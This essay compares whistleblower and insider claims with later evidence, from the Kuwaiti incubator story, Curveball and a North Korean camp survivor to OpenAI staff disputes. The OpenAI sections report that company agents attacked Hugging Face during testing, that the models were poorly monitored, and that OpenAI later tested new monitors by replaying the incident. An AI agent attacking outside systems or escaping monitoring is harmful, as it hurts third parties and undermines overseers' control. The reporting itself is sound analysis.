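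Kuwait reopened at the end of February 1991, and from March 12 to 31 Middle East Watch visited the hospitals in the story. It found about 90 incubators at the Maternity Hospital, with none missing. Staff had hidden some of them so that the Iraqis couldn't take them. By the second or third week of August 1990, only 18 babies there were in incubators.

The burial register at al-Rigga cemetery probably explains where the doctors' accounts came from. It recorded only one mass burial of infants, of 30 on August 24. Nineteen of them had died before the invasion. Families had fled without collecting their dead, and the hospital morgues had filled up. So the doctors may have buried an unusual number of babies and guessed wrongly at the cause.

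Hospital staff denied that the killings had happened where they worked, but some thought they might have happened elsewhere. Staff at the Maternity Hospital suggested al-Addan, among other places, and the director of al-Addan had heard reports about the Maternity Hospital. An investigator who only counted people who had heard of incubator deaths could have found some at both hospitals.

Amnesty's own team reached Kuwait on March 28. On April 19 the organisation announced that the story "did not stand up".

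The US embassy in Kuwait still disagreed. In a February 1992 cable, it said that nurses, doctors and others had told its officers they had seen such deaths. In one account from al-Addan, four babies died after soldiers demanded the ventilators and incubators, which differs from Nayirah's account. The embassy also wrote of listening to witnesses of atrocities: "You hear something horribly true". Experiments on lie detection suggest that this feeling is a very poor guide to whether a witness is telling the truth. Middle East Watch replied that nobody defending the story had named a single dead infant or bereaved parent. The registers rule out killing on the scale that Amnesty had reported, but they can't so easily rule out one small incident.

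Outsiders learned who Nayirah was only in January 1992, long after the hospital visits. Her identity gave them a reason to distrust her, but the incubators and the burial register had already shown that the story was false. Hill & Knowlton responded that she had worked at al-Addan under an assumed name, but nobody had publicly proved that she was there.

Amnesty's team confirmed that its December report on the occupation gave an accurate overall picture of the violations, which included hundreds of killings and cases of torture. The false story still did harm. President George Bush had repeated it several times, and several senators cited it when they voted for war. As an example of longer-term harm, Middle East Watch pointed to false British and French stories about German soldiers bayoneting Belgian babies in the First World War, which made people slower to believe reports of Nazi death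 camps in the Second.

### Iraq: one engineer and a hundred reports

Curveball was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer who told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile units, to hide them from UN inspectors. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, he described seven units and said that Iraq kept them in six places and that three had started production.

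The Germans questioned Curveball and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the US Defense Department's branch for human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, it sent out almost 100 reports based on what he said. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), part of a presidential inquiry into the intelligence failure, the Germans refused the Americans access to him, saying that he wouldn't talk to Americans and spoke no English. One American official met him in May 2000 to look for signs that he had been exposed to a biological agent in an accident he had described. The evaluation was inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover.

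Nobody in Washington took full responsibility for checking him. Defense HUMINT regarded itself as a "conduit" and left the analysts who read the reports to decide whether he was telling the truth. They could judge whether the machinery might work, but they couldn't establish whether he had ever worked on it.

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies published a joint assessment that Iraq had biological weapons. It called Curveball "an Iraqi defector deemed credible". The WMD Commission thought the agencies had meant only that his reports were technically plausible, but readers outside the agencies would naturally have taken the phrase to mean that he was reliable.

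#### The supporting sources

The joint assessment attributed its claim about the mobile units to "multiple sensitive sources". Three other people had reported something similar, but only once each.

The first, another asylum seeker, reported in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities, then contradicted this in October 2003. Defense HUMINT never explained the contradiction or withdrew the report.

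The second source had connections to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that opposed Saddam Hussein. The CIA and a foreign intelligence service judged him a fabricator, and Defense HUMINT reported this in a notice in May 2002. However, it didn't withdraw his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember that the report came from a discredited man. By July they were using it again. The report went into the October assessment and then into Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003.

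That left one man who had described fermentation equipment on trucks and railway cars. The public version of the WMD Commission's study contains almost nothing else about him.

A CIA memorandum of December 2002 gave further reasons to believe Curveball: his reports were detailed, buildings stood where he said they did, UN inspectors had found Iraqi military documents about "mobile fermentation", and American contractors had replicated his design and found that it worked. But Milton Leitenberg, an arms control expert, later concluded that the replication consisted of drawings and that nobody had built even a mock-up, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

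A CIA officer who doubted Curveball argued that his knowledge of the buildings showed only that he had been there. An engineer who had worked in Baghdad would have known where they were whether or not Iraq was making weapons in trucks. The "mobile fermentation" documents are harder to dismiss because they suggested that Iraq had at least considered the idea, though they didn't show that it had built anything.

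#### How the warnings got lost

Several people had doubts about Curveball before the war. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he said. That autumn the head of the CIA division that dealt with the Germans had lunch with one of their representatives. The German called Curveball "crazy", worried that he was making things up, and warned that his service would deny this if asked.

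The division chief said he passed this on to three offices, but at the time he thought it was "no big deal". He assumed the agency had plenty of other evidence for the mobile units and couldn't imagine that Curveball was "it". The analysts who knew how much depended on Curveball were defending him.

The two sides met on December 19. The doubting officer said that nobody had properly vetted Curveball, that his reports had improved suspiciously over time, and that he had become less helpful once he had the right to stay in Germany. An analyst replied that his information was detailed and technically accurate. The official who had called the meeting considered the analyst the "master" of the case and played down the objections in his written summary. The doubting officer said the CIA's head of operations then told her that analysts should make such judgements, but he didn't remember the conversation.

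The WMD Commission concluded that criticism of Curveball seemed to become milder as people wrote it down and passed it up the hierarchy. It found no evidence that the doubts reached Powell, who had spent days trying to remove weak material from his speech.

The commission had full access to the documents and interviewed hundreds of officials, but it couldn't establish some of what happened inside the CIA. The division chief said he warned the agency's director, George Tenet, by phone the night before the speech. Tenet agreed they had spoken but said Curveball never came up. The official who called the December 19 meeting couldn't specifically recall one the day before, but an email written afterwards showed that it had taken place and what it was about. Nobody seems to have left a similar record of the phone call.

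#### What contradicted him

Some physical evidence against Curveball was available before the war. In 2001 two foreign services noticed that satellite images of one site showed a wall across the route he said the trailers used. American analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool satellites. In a memorandum, the CIA similarly treated years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the units were well hidden.

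After the invasion, investigators could talk to people who had known him. His supervisors said his office had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed it had started the secret programme. The programme's supposed designers had never heard of him. He claimed to have been present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers, but relatives said he was abroad at the time, and travel records confirmed it.

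For a time, two trailers that troops found in Iraq seemed to prove him right. When analysts showed him photographs of the trailers, he recognised parts of them, so his story and the trailers appeared to confirm each other. But the Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers were almost certainly designed to produce hydrogen.

The Germans finally let the CIA question Curveball in March 2004. He couldn't explain the wall, and in May the agency formally declared his reporting fabricated and withdrew it. Managers had been slow to do this, partly because they worried about how it would look. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that CIA analysts who argued after the war that the agency should admit it had been duped lost their jobs.

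Accounts also differ on what he had claimed. Five German intelligence officials told the journalists Drogin and Goetz that Curveball never said he had made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them, and that the Americans exaggerated. This is hard to reconcile with the accident, which he supposedly witnessed during a production run. The officials had their own reputations to protect, but a claim can easily become exaggerated when it passes through two agencies and a translation. The CIA asked for transcripts of his interviews less than two weeks before Powell's speech. Three days later, on the deadline, its officers were still trying to get them.

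The finding about mobile laboratories did not hold up at all. The rest of the case against Iraq relied on other evidence, but it held up badly too. Most of the agencies concluded from Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes that it was restarting its nuclear programme, but the tubes turned out to be for rockets. More sources would therefore not necessarily have prevented the analysts' errors. Their initial suspicion was reasonable because Iraq had hidden weapons before, but they came to demand proof that it had no weapons.

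### North Korea: a survivor who changed his story

Shin Dong-hyuk's story was already famous when he testified to the UN commission on North Korea in August 2013. The American journalist Blaine Harden had published a book about him, *Escape from Camp 14*, the year before, and it eventually appeared in 27 languages, according to St. Louis Jewish Light's *North Korean gulag survivor honored by Jewish groups recants escape testimony* (2015). Nobody else was known to have escaped from Camp 14, so no other former prisoner could easily contradict him.

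In October 2014 North Korea released a video in which Shin's father called him a liar and denied that the family had been in a labour camp. Shin had long believed his father was dead. He said the authorities must have coerced his father, according to Rappler. But on January 16, 2015, Shin admitted to Harden that he had misrepresented important parts of his story, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Celebrated Korean gulag defector changes story. Does that change the truth?*

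NK News reported that Shin's changes concerned his time in Camp 14 and the age at which guards tortured him. Harden said, in a news report archived by News Sniffer, that Shin had "substantially changed the dates and places of major events". Shin maintained that the torture and suffering were real.

The video may even have supported Shin's new version. The blog post *Forgive Shin Dong Hyok the man* (2015) argues that details in the father's statements fitted Shin's revised claim that he grew up in a different camp. An analyst who knew North Korea's districts in great detail had worked this out, and the blogger would otherwise not have known what to believe.

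North Korea claimed that Shin's admissions invalidated the commission's findings. Kirby answered that Shin was one of 300 witnesses and that his partial retraction was "not significant" for the report, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN panel on North Korean abuses says report still stands*. His fellow commissioner Marzuki Darusman told reporters that Shin's story was still mostly valid, Vatican Radio (2015) reported. Darusman's assessment was generous, since Shin had changed when and where the main events happened.

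The figure of 300 roughly fits the commission's own count of its hearings and interviews. But Kirby undercounted the report's references to Shin. NK News quoted him as saying that it referred to Shin "twice I think", but parts of Shin's story appear in at least four paragraphs of the commission's detailed findings, published by the UN Human Rights Council.

A more useful test is to remove his account and see what evidence remains in those paragraphs. One is about the authorities imprisoning whole families for a relative's offence. Another witness said this happened to her family, so that finding stands. The paragraph on torture and other punishments also stands, because it includes accounts from a former guard and two other prisoners.

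The other two depend more on Shin. One describes fences, minefields and guard posts that make escape nearly impossible, and his escape is the only individual story in it. The other says the camps expected even children to denounce their parents. Its only example is Shin, who said that at 13 he reported his mother and brother for planning to escape and then had to watch their executions.

For that incident the commission cited only Shin's testimony at the hearing, despite its two-source rule. It may have had confidential support that it didn't mention, or it may have believed him. A sceptical lawyer could also have asked why, if Shin had reported the escape plan himself, guards tortured him for six months to find out whether he knew about it. A guard might have taken credit for the tip, but the commission's account gives no explanation.

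So Kirby was right that the main findings didn't depend on Shin, but he was less convincing when he played down the error. In *Is western media an unwitting ally of North Korea's propaganda?*, he called it a "trifle" that Shin may have been in another camp, since every camp was horrible. But his own commission had carefully distinguished camps that held people until they died from those that sometimes released them. If nobody could tell that Shin had named the wrong camp, some of the less famous witnesses may also have made mistakes that nobody has found.

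Kirby also complained that the media had turned a few refugees into "poster children" and made the whole community's credibility depend on them. He had a point, since the Asia Society described Shin's book as having "formed the basis of a UN inquiry". Readers who believed that would expect the inquiry's findings to be discredited along with Shin's account.

### How false accounts come to light

The evidence that discredited these accounts came from records people had made for other reasons, such as a burial register, travel records and satellite photographs, not from watching the witnesses closely for signs of lying. The clerk at al-Rigga wasn't trying to prove or disprove anything about incubators, which is a good reason to trust the entry for August 24.

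The false accounts were usually exposed only after the closed place opened. Nayirah's story was exposed after about six months and Curveball's after more than four years. Although North Korea remained closed, the government Shin had accused supplied the evidence that made him change his story. The government was plainly trying to discredit him, but his own admission meant that nobody had to rely on its word.

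Some of the evidence was available much earlier, but analysts explained away the wall and Kuwaiti officials explained away the incubators. During the occupation, when journalists saw incubators in Kuwaiti hospitals, officials said Iraq had brought them back for show. In January 1992 Kuwait's ambassador said the ones investigators had seen after the liberation were replacements. If missing incubators would have confirmed the story, finding them in place should have counted against it. People who believe a claim should say beforehand what would make them doubt it.

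Publicity helped expose two of the false accounts, though slowly. Nayirah had named a hospital, so investigators knew where to look, and Shin's father could respond only because the story was public. But publicity didn't verify either account. Huge numbers of people heard Shin's story over nearly three years without catching the errors. Partial publicity can be worse than none. Nayirah's audience heard all of her testimony but didn't know the one fact that would have made them cautious. When an AI company employee testifies anonymously, someone the audience trusts should at least know who the person is and check for ties to a rival, a lawsuit or a campaign.

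Curveball's case shows the danger of secrecy, because the people who relied on him hadn't met him and most of those who had didn't know how much depended on him. A newspaper can get into the same position if one reporter knows the source and another writes the story. It can also mislead readers as the joint assessment did, by writing that "several employees" described a problem when one described it at length and two mentioned it once.

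How much of a finding survived a false account depended partly on how many separate accounts supported it. The UN commission could discard Shin's account and still find that the camps existed, because many others had described them. Without Curveball's account, the American agencies had nothing left to support their claim. Having several witnesses doesn't guarantee separate accounts, however. Amnesty had several for the incubator story, but they worked for the same employer, had heard the same rumour and were probably describing the same burial.

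Shin's retraction doesn't show how many of the commission's 300 witnesses were wrong. North Korea used a video of his father to challenge him because he was famous, and it probably wouldn't have done the same to an obscure witness who mixed up two camps. The number of witnesses who made errors could be much higher than one. Shin may also be unusual, since he had told his story more often and to a larger audience than almost anyone else.

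When an account turns out to be false, someone has to find everything that relied on it. Nobody did this for the exile group's source, and his report was back in use about two months after the notice that called him a fabricator. An inquiry into an AI company could keep a list of which conclusions depend on which witness. If Ana turned out to be wrong about who ordered the monitoring system turned off, the inquiry could withdraw what it had said about her manager and keep what it had learned from the logs.

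## AI staff claims compared with later documents and admissions

Leaked documents, companies' corrections of their own denials and sworn testimony have since made some claims by AI company staff easier for outsiders to judge. The best-documented of these claims concern OpenAI. Its staff may simply have quit and talked more often than staff elsewhere, and Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company produced sworn testimony that would not otherwise have become public.

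### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 former employees said OpenAI threatened to cancel equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. At first the evidence was mostly their word. Daniel Kokotajlo said he had given up equity to keep the right to criticise OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. His willingness to lose the money suggests he was sincere, but he could have misread the terms, and others who left might have received different ones.

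Colleagues who had signed couldn't help, because Vox reported that the agreement forbade them to mention that it existed.

On May 18 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI's exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said the company had never used it and he hadn't known about it. Four days later Vox published extracts from the founding documents of the entity that held staff equity. Those documents, which Altman had signed in April 2023, gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' vested equity. OpenAI then told former employees that it wouldn't enforce the terms, and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

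The contracts and Altman's admission confirmed that the threat existed. His signature makes it harder to believe that he knew nothing about it, though chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely. The documents don't contradict his statement that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, but this is a weaker defence than it sounds, because people who give in to a threat don't find out whether it would have been carried out.

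### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In June 2024 Kokotajlo told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. The two companies had a joint "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review new models before public release. Kokotajlo said someone had told him that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval.

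The most serious part of Kokotajlo's claim was therefore second-hand. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied it, saying the test hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. A careful reader would probably have sided with Microsoft, because Shaw could ask the engineers who ran the test, while Kokotajlo had worked for a different company.

After the article appeared, Microsoft changed its answer and said that Bing had run small tests using an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the joint board hadn't reviewed them beforehand. This admission is about as strong as corroboration gets without the records, because Microsoft had no reason to admit to something it had just denied if it hadn't done it.

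Shaw may well have been sincere the first time. A press officer usually repeats what someone else in the company told him, so his denial was probably second-hand too. Just as outsiders ask an employee how he knows what he claims, they should ask a company who checked its denial and how.

Kokotajlo also said that the joint board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the test. Microsoft's correction doesn't show whether that is true. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors found out about the test only because an employee stopped one of them after a board meeting. If so, even the people legally responsible for OpenAI relied on an insider to learn of the test.

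### Ilya Sutskever's memo

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days, after 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding his return. Six months later, Transformer could rely only on press reports to describe the case against him. According to one report, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had compiled 20 examples of Altman misleading executives. In October 2025, lawyers in Musk's lawsuit questioned Sutskever under oath, and outsiders learned more about what he had given the board.

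Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He had worked with Altman for years and could describe their own dealings firsthand, but he testified that most of the memo's screenshots and several of its allegations came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer.

One allegation was that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever said he had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another executive. He hadn't asked Lightcap about it. The story reached the directors through three people, none of whom had made Y Combinator's decision. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, denied in 2024 that it had fired Altman. He said Altman had to choose between running it and OpenAI, and chose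 OpenAI. Graham has long admired Altman, but he was in a position to know why Altman left.

Another of Murati's complaints was much stronger, because she had heard the disputed statement herself and checked it with the person most likely to know. According to Hagey, Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need to go to the joint safety board. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who said he hadn't said that. Altman could still have misunderstood something the lawyer said, so the exchange is better evidence that Altman was wrong than that he lied.

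Altman had reportedly led one director to believe that another director, Tasha McCauley, wanted Helen Toner off the board. This was one matter the directors could check among themselves, because they only had to ask McCauley.

The board did little other checking. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's next board, found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. They had read the memo and spoken to Murati, but they still had only one source, because the account they heard from Sutskever was hers.

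WilmerHale also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees could not share information with the investigators confidentially. The review is therefore poor evidence that staff had nothing more to tell.

Sutskever said in his deposition that he had fully believed Murati and had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. His oath gives outsiders good reason to believe his account of what Murati told him, but it doesn't make her claims more likely to be true.

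### A letter about a breakthrough

Another claim about Altman's dismissal held up much less well. Days after the dismissal, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery, linked to a project called Q*, that they said could threaten humanity. Reuters cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, who listed the letter among the board's reasons for dismissing Altman. Reuters hadn't seen the letter, and an unnamed person told The Verge that the board never received it.

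The project was real, and Altman later called the story an "unfortunate leak". But WilmerHale found that the directors hadn't acted because of concerns about safety or the pace of development. Toner, who had no reason to protect Altman, said publicly that they could no longer trust what he told them, and Sutskever's memo was also about Altman's honesty. So the claim about why the board acted was wrong or badly overstated, whether or not anybody wrote the letter.

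Two people could easily have made this mistake honestly. The board had given the staff almost no explanation for a shocking decision, and a frightening discovery would have explained it well. Anyone who knew that Q* existed could have linked it to the decision and then told a colleague.

### Saunders's claim about stealing GPT-4

Saunders told the Senate in 2024 that he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models. Reuters reported on security at the company in November 2026, in an article carried by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and had taken them to top executives and the board.

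Their main example was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones they didn't work on. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, though one of the five and the company said OpenAI had since restricted access to sensitive work.

This supports Saunders's general claim that OpenAI didn't prioritize security, but it doesn't confirm his specific claim that engineers could bypass a control and take the model itself. The five described a company that let its engineers read too much. Someone could use the code to learn how a model works, and perhaps where the company keeps its weights, without being able to copy the weights.

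OpenAI's reply doesn't refute him either. It said the shared repository doesn't contain model weights and that the company keeps much of its most sensitive work separately, under strict controls. Saunders never said the weights were in the repository, and he left OpenAI more than two years before it replied.

The report should change an outsider's mind less if people often complain about security at companies without the hole Saunders described. Suppose such complaints were 80% likely if the hole existed and 50% likely if it didn't. The likelihood ratio would be 1.6, enough to raise a 50% belief in his claim to 62%. Reuters didn't name the five people, and the increase would be smaller if they included Saunders or his friends.

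An outsider looking for more reports could easily count this one twice, because UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* credits NDTV for the story but describes the same five sources, repository and executive in charge of fixing the problems.

People outside the company provided more independent evidence. Security researchers told The New York Times in September 2026 that they had found bugs that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications, and other flaws that would have exposed its code and users' chat logs. They said the company at first disregarded their reports, while OpenAI said it took immediate action. The researchers had no stake in any dispute between OpenAI and its former staff, though finding bugs at a famous company helps a researcher's career. Bug reports and replies are dated, so someone could establish how quickly the company acted. But these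 flaws existed in 2026, so they provide little evidence about the weights in 2023.

OpenAI's behaviour is better evidence than its press statements. In August 2026 it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters's sources. A company wouldn't do that if it thought its security was fine. However, the move may have been a response only to the Hugging Face break-in the month before, and not to older problems.

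Former employees told Reuters they weren't surprised when OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room in October 2026. This is very weak evidence, because people say that after most scandals. The criminal case is more informative. Federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with planting the device, and a court filing alleges that he used an AI tool meant for staff to find documents about executives' trips to Saudi Arabia. If that's true, an ordinary engineer could find information he had no need for, as the five sources said, but it doesn't show that he could have taken a model.

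### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In September 2026, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. They worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time.

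The New York Times had seen the messages, which makes this much stronger evidence than a former employee's recollection. After a disaster, many people sincerely remember having seen it coming, but an email sent months earlier can't be the product of hindsight. The messages also show that executives knew about the concern, which would otherwise have been hard to establish.

Other parts of the story depend on the employees' word, including their claim that OpenAI added no security measures after their warning, which an email can't show. The headline also goes further than the article, since executives who answered the employees and overruled them didn't exactly ignore them. In DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries the same report, an OpenAI spokesman said the company took all safety concerns seriously but recognised "a need to move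 faster". He didn't deny that the exchange took place.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats repeated the story in an October 29 letter to Altman. Their letter cites The New York Times, so it isn't a second source for the warnings. It does add that OpenAI didn't mention its own staff's warnings when it replied to questions from Casar on August 31. The reply could have been entirely accurate and still have omitted something Congress would have wanted to know.

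Better monitoring might have caught the break-in. On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that it had replayed the incident through its new monitors, which flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. This partly concedes that the two employees were worried about the right thing, but it is only weak evidence because OpenAI built the monitors after it knew what had happened. A monitor tuned to catch a known attack will catch it on a replay, but it might miss the next one or raise false alarms every day.

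### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

The dispute over Balesni, Korbak and Wang started with a leak on September 1, 2026, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. All three had worked on keeping models' written reasoning visible to people, and Balesni had shared a proposal on the subject with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research.

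OpenAI suspected the three researchers of giving its secrets to Greenblatt, and suspected Greenblatt of passing them to the press. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to Greenblatt on the encrypted messaging app Signal to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to October 1.

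#### What each side says

The researchers went public a week later. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only orally, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) quotes his post, in which he said nobody told him what he had done wrong or when. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026).

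In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source for The Information. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also said they had talked to board members and senior executives about their outside contacts. According to the letter, as quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

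OpenAI responded on October 9 in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It didn't describe the breach. It also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

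That last sentence is easier to disprove than the rest because one clear counterexample would be enough. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi points to Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner says this was a pretext and he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. His case has the same problem as the new one, since both sides agree he shared a document with outsiders but disagree about why the company cared.

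#### Where the accounts overlap

The two sides disagree about less than their statements suggest. Korbak doesn't deny using Signal, and OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it hadn't approved Signal, but that using the app wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive email to an executive, reported it immediately and shared it with nobody. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing that executive's email, but the company's spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

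Those two statements are hard to reconcile. Wang could be misreporting what she heard, or the person who dismissed her may have given a reason the company doesn't stand by. OpenAI may also object to something she did after reading the email, which would fit its reference to a breach that the letter left out. A recording or written notes of the meeting would rule out at least one of these explanations.

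The disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and people with nothing to hide do use them. But when the messages were deleted, he and Balesni also lost the best evidence that they had shared nothing secret. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters, but he would presumably deny it whether or not he had done it.

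The company's refusal to explain is also weak evidence, because an employer with a good case would often stay quiet. KJZZ reported that Balesni invited OpenAI to put its concerns in writing and predicted that it wouldn't, saying the dismissals were pretextual. OpenAI said the next day that a public back and forth wouldn't be productive, and the three later said they still hadn't received a written explanation.

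#### Whether safety advocacy was the reason

The timing and the choice of people look suspicious because OpenAI dismissed three outspoken safety researchers on the same day, soon after two of them had helped investigate its worst public failure. However, a leak inquiry would naturally start with employees who talk to outside safety researchers, and most of those employees worry about safety, so an honest inquiry could have ended with the same three suspects.

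OpenAI employs many other critics. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of its employees signed a petition to slow the development of advanced AI. Before his dismissal, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. This is evidence against the idea that the company dismissed everyone who complained, but weaker evidence against the idea that it made an example of three prominent people. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns.

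Balesni has suggested a third explanation. Part of him hoped it had only been "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. This is quite plausible, since the company had begun urgently tightening security in August and its managers may have sincerely believed in a leak that the three had nothing to do with. In that case, OpenAI's denial of retaliation would be honest, but the dismissals would still be unjust.

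Records inside OpenAI could probably decide between these explanations:

- the file of the leak investigation, with the date on which each of the three became a suspect and the evidence for it;
- messages between the managers who made the decision, from before October 1;
- Balesni's proposal in its internal version and in the version he gave Greenblatt, along with the permission he says OpenAI gave him to talk to Greenblatt;
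- Korbak's messages to METR on OpenAI's Slack, and any rules that OpenAI gave him for that work;
- Wang's request to lose her access to the executive's email, the access log, and her report of the mistake;
- the outcome for the other employees whom security staff questioned about the leak.

The last of these may be the most useful. If employees who said little about safety had also used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, the company's explanation would look much weaker. Retaliation would look less likely if OpenAI had dismissed or disciplined them too.

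#### Later developments

In their letter of October 29, the House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by November 13 what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", which is sensible wording because their description of the dismissals relies on press reports and the two sides' public statements.

The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with outside auditors, and Balesni was particularly worried about METR. That hasn't happened, and on November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, including METR, according to thezvi.

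The three said what they feared might happen and asked the company not to do it, so it would be unfair to count this as a failed prediction. Their letter may have made it harder for OpenAI to withdraw, and warnings that people act on often look mistaken afterwards. The agreements are also weak evidence about why OpenAI dismissed the researchers, because the company had promised weeks before the dismissals to bring in outside evaluators.

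### How the claims turned out

These cases can't give a reliable accuracy rate for AI staff. Contracts and product tests are more likely than motives to leave records, so claims about them are over-represented among settled claims. True claims may also be easier to settle than false ones, because a contract can leak only if it exists.

Suppose staff make 100 claims, of which 60 are true and 40 are false. Later evidence confirms 30 of the true claims but disproves only five of the false ones. Staff would then have been right in 30 of the 35 settled cases, or 86%, although only 60% of all their claims were true. The settled cases could instead understate staff accuracy if companies put more effort into disproving false claims than outsiders put into confirming true ones. Nobody knows how large either effect is.

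| Claim | Type | Company's answer | What surfaced later | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI threatened the vested equity of staff who left | Backed by a document | The provision existed, but OpenAI never used it | Contracts, and papers that Altman had signed | Confirmed |
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval | Heard from someone else | Microsoft denied using any OpenAI model | Microsoft's corrected statement | Confirmed |
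| Altman repeatedly lied to executives and set them against each other | Some first-hand, much of it from Murati | A review found that his conduct didn't require removal | Sutskever's deposition | Partly supported |
| A letter about a breakthrough helped cause Altman's dismissal | Colleagues' motives | An unnamed source said the board never received it | WilmerHale's findings and Toner's account | Contradicted as to the cause |
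| Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | First-hand | OpenAI says it invests heavily in security | Reports of lax security in general | Unresolved |
| Executives put release dates ahead of concerns about monitoring | Backed by a document | OpenAI says it takes concerns seriously | Emails that reporters saw | Partly supported |
| OpenAI dismissed three researchers for safety advocacy | Colleagues' motives | They broke rules on sensitive information | No decisive records | Unresolved |

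## Public hearings, open letters and surveys of AI staff

No public hearing settled any of those claims. Sutskever's deposition was useful partly because lawyers could question him about a memo he had written. Most of what the public hears from AI staff comes from hearings, open letters and surveys, which rarely start from such a document. A hearing can show whether people will repeat a claim under oath and how they answer questions about it. An open letter shows how many people will sign a particular text. A survey can show how common a belief is if enough of the right people answer.

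### Two hearings

Saunders and Toner testified at the Senate hearing on September 17, 2024 with Margaret Mitchell, a former research scientist at Google, and David Evan Harris, who had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta. Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, records that the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, swore in all four together and added their written statements to the record. Executives had testified to the subcommittee before, but none was on the witness list that day.

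Blumenthal said that all four witnesses had been involved in developing AI and had seen firsthand how the companies dealt with safety. This somewhat overstated the involvement of Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board while working full-time at a Georgetown University research centre. Saunders had worked behind the access controls he described. Both testified under oath, but they had very different opportunities to know what happened inside the company.

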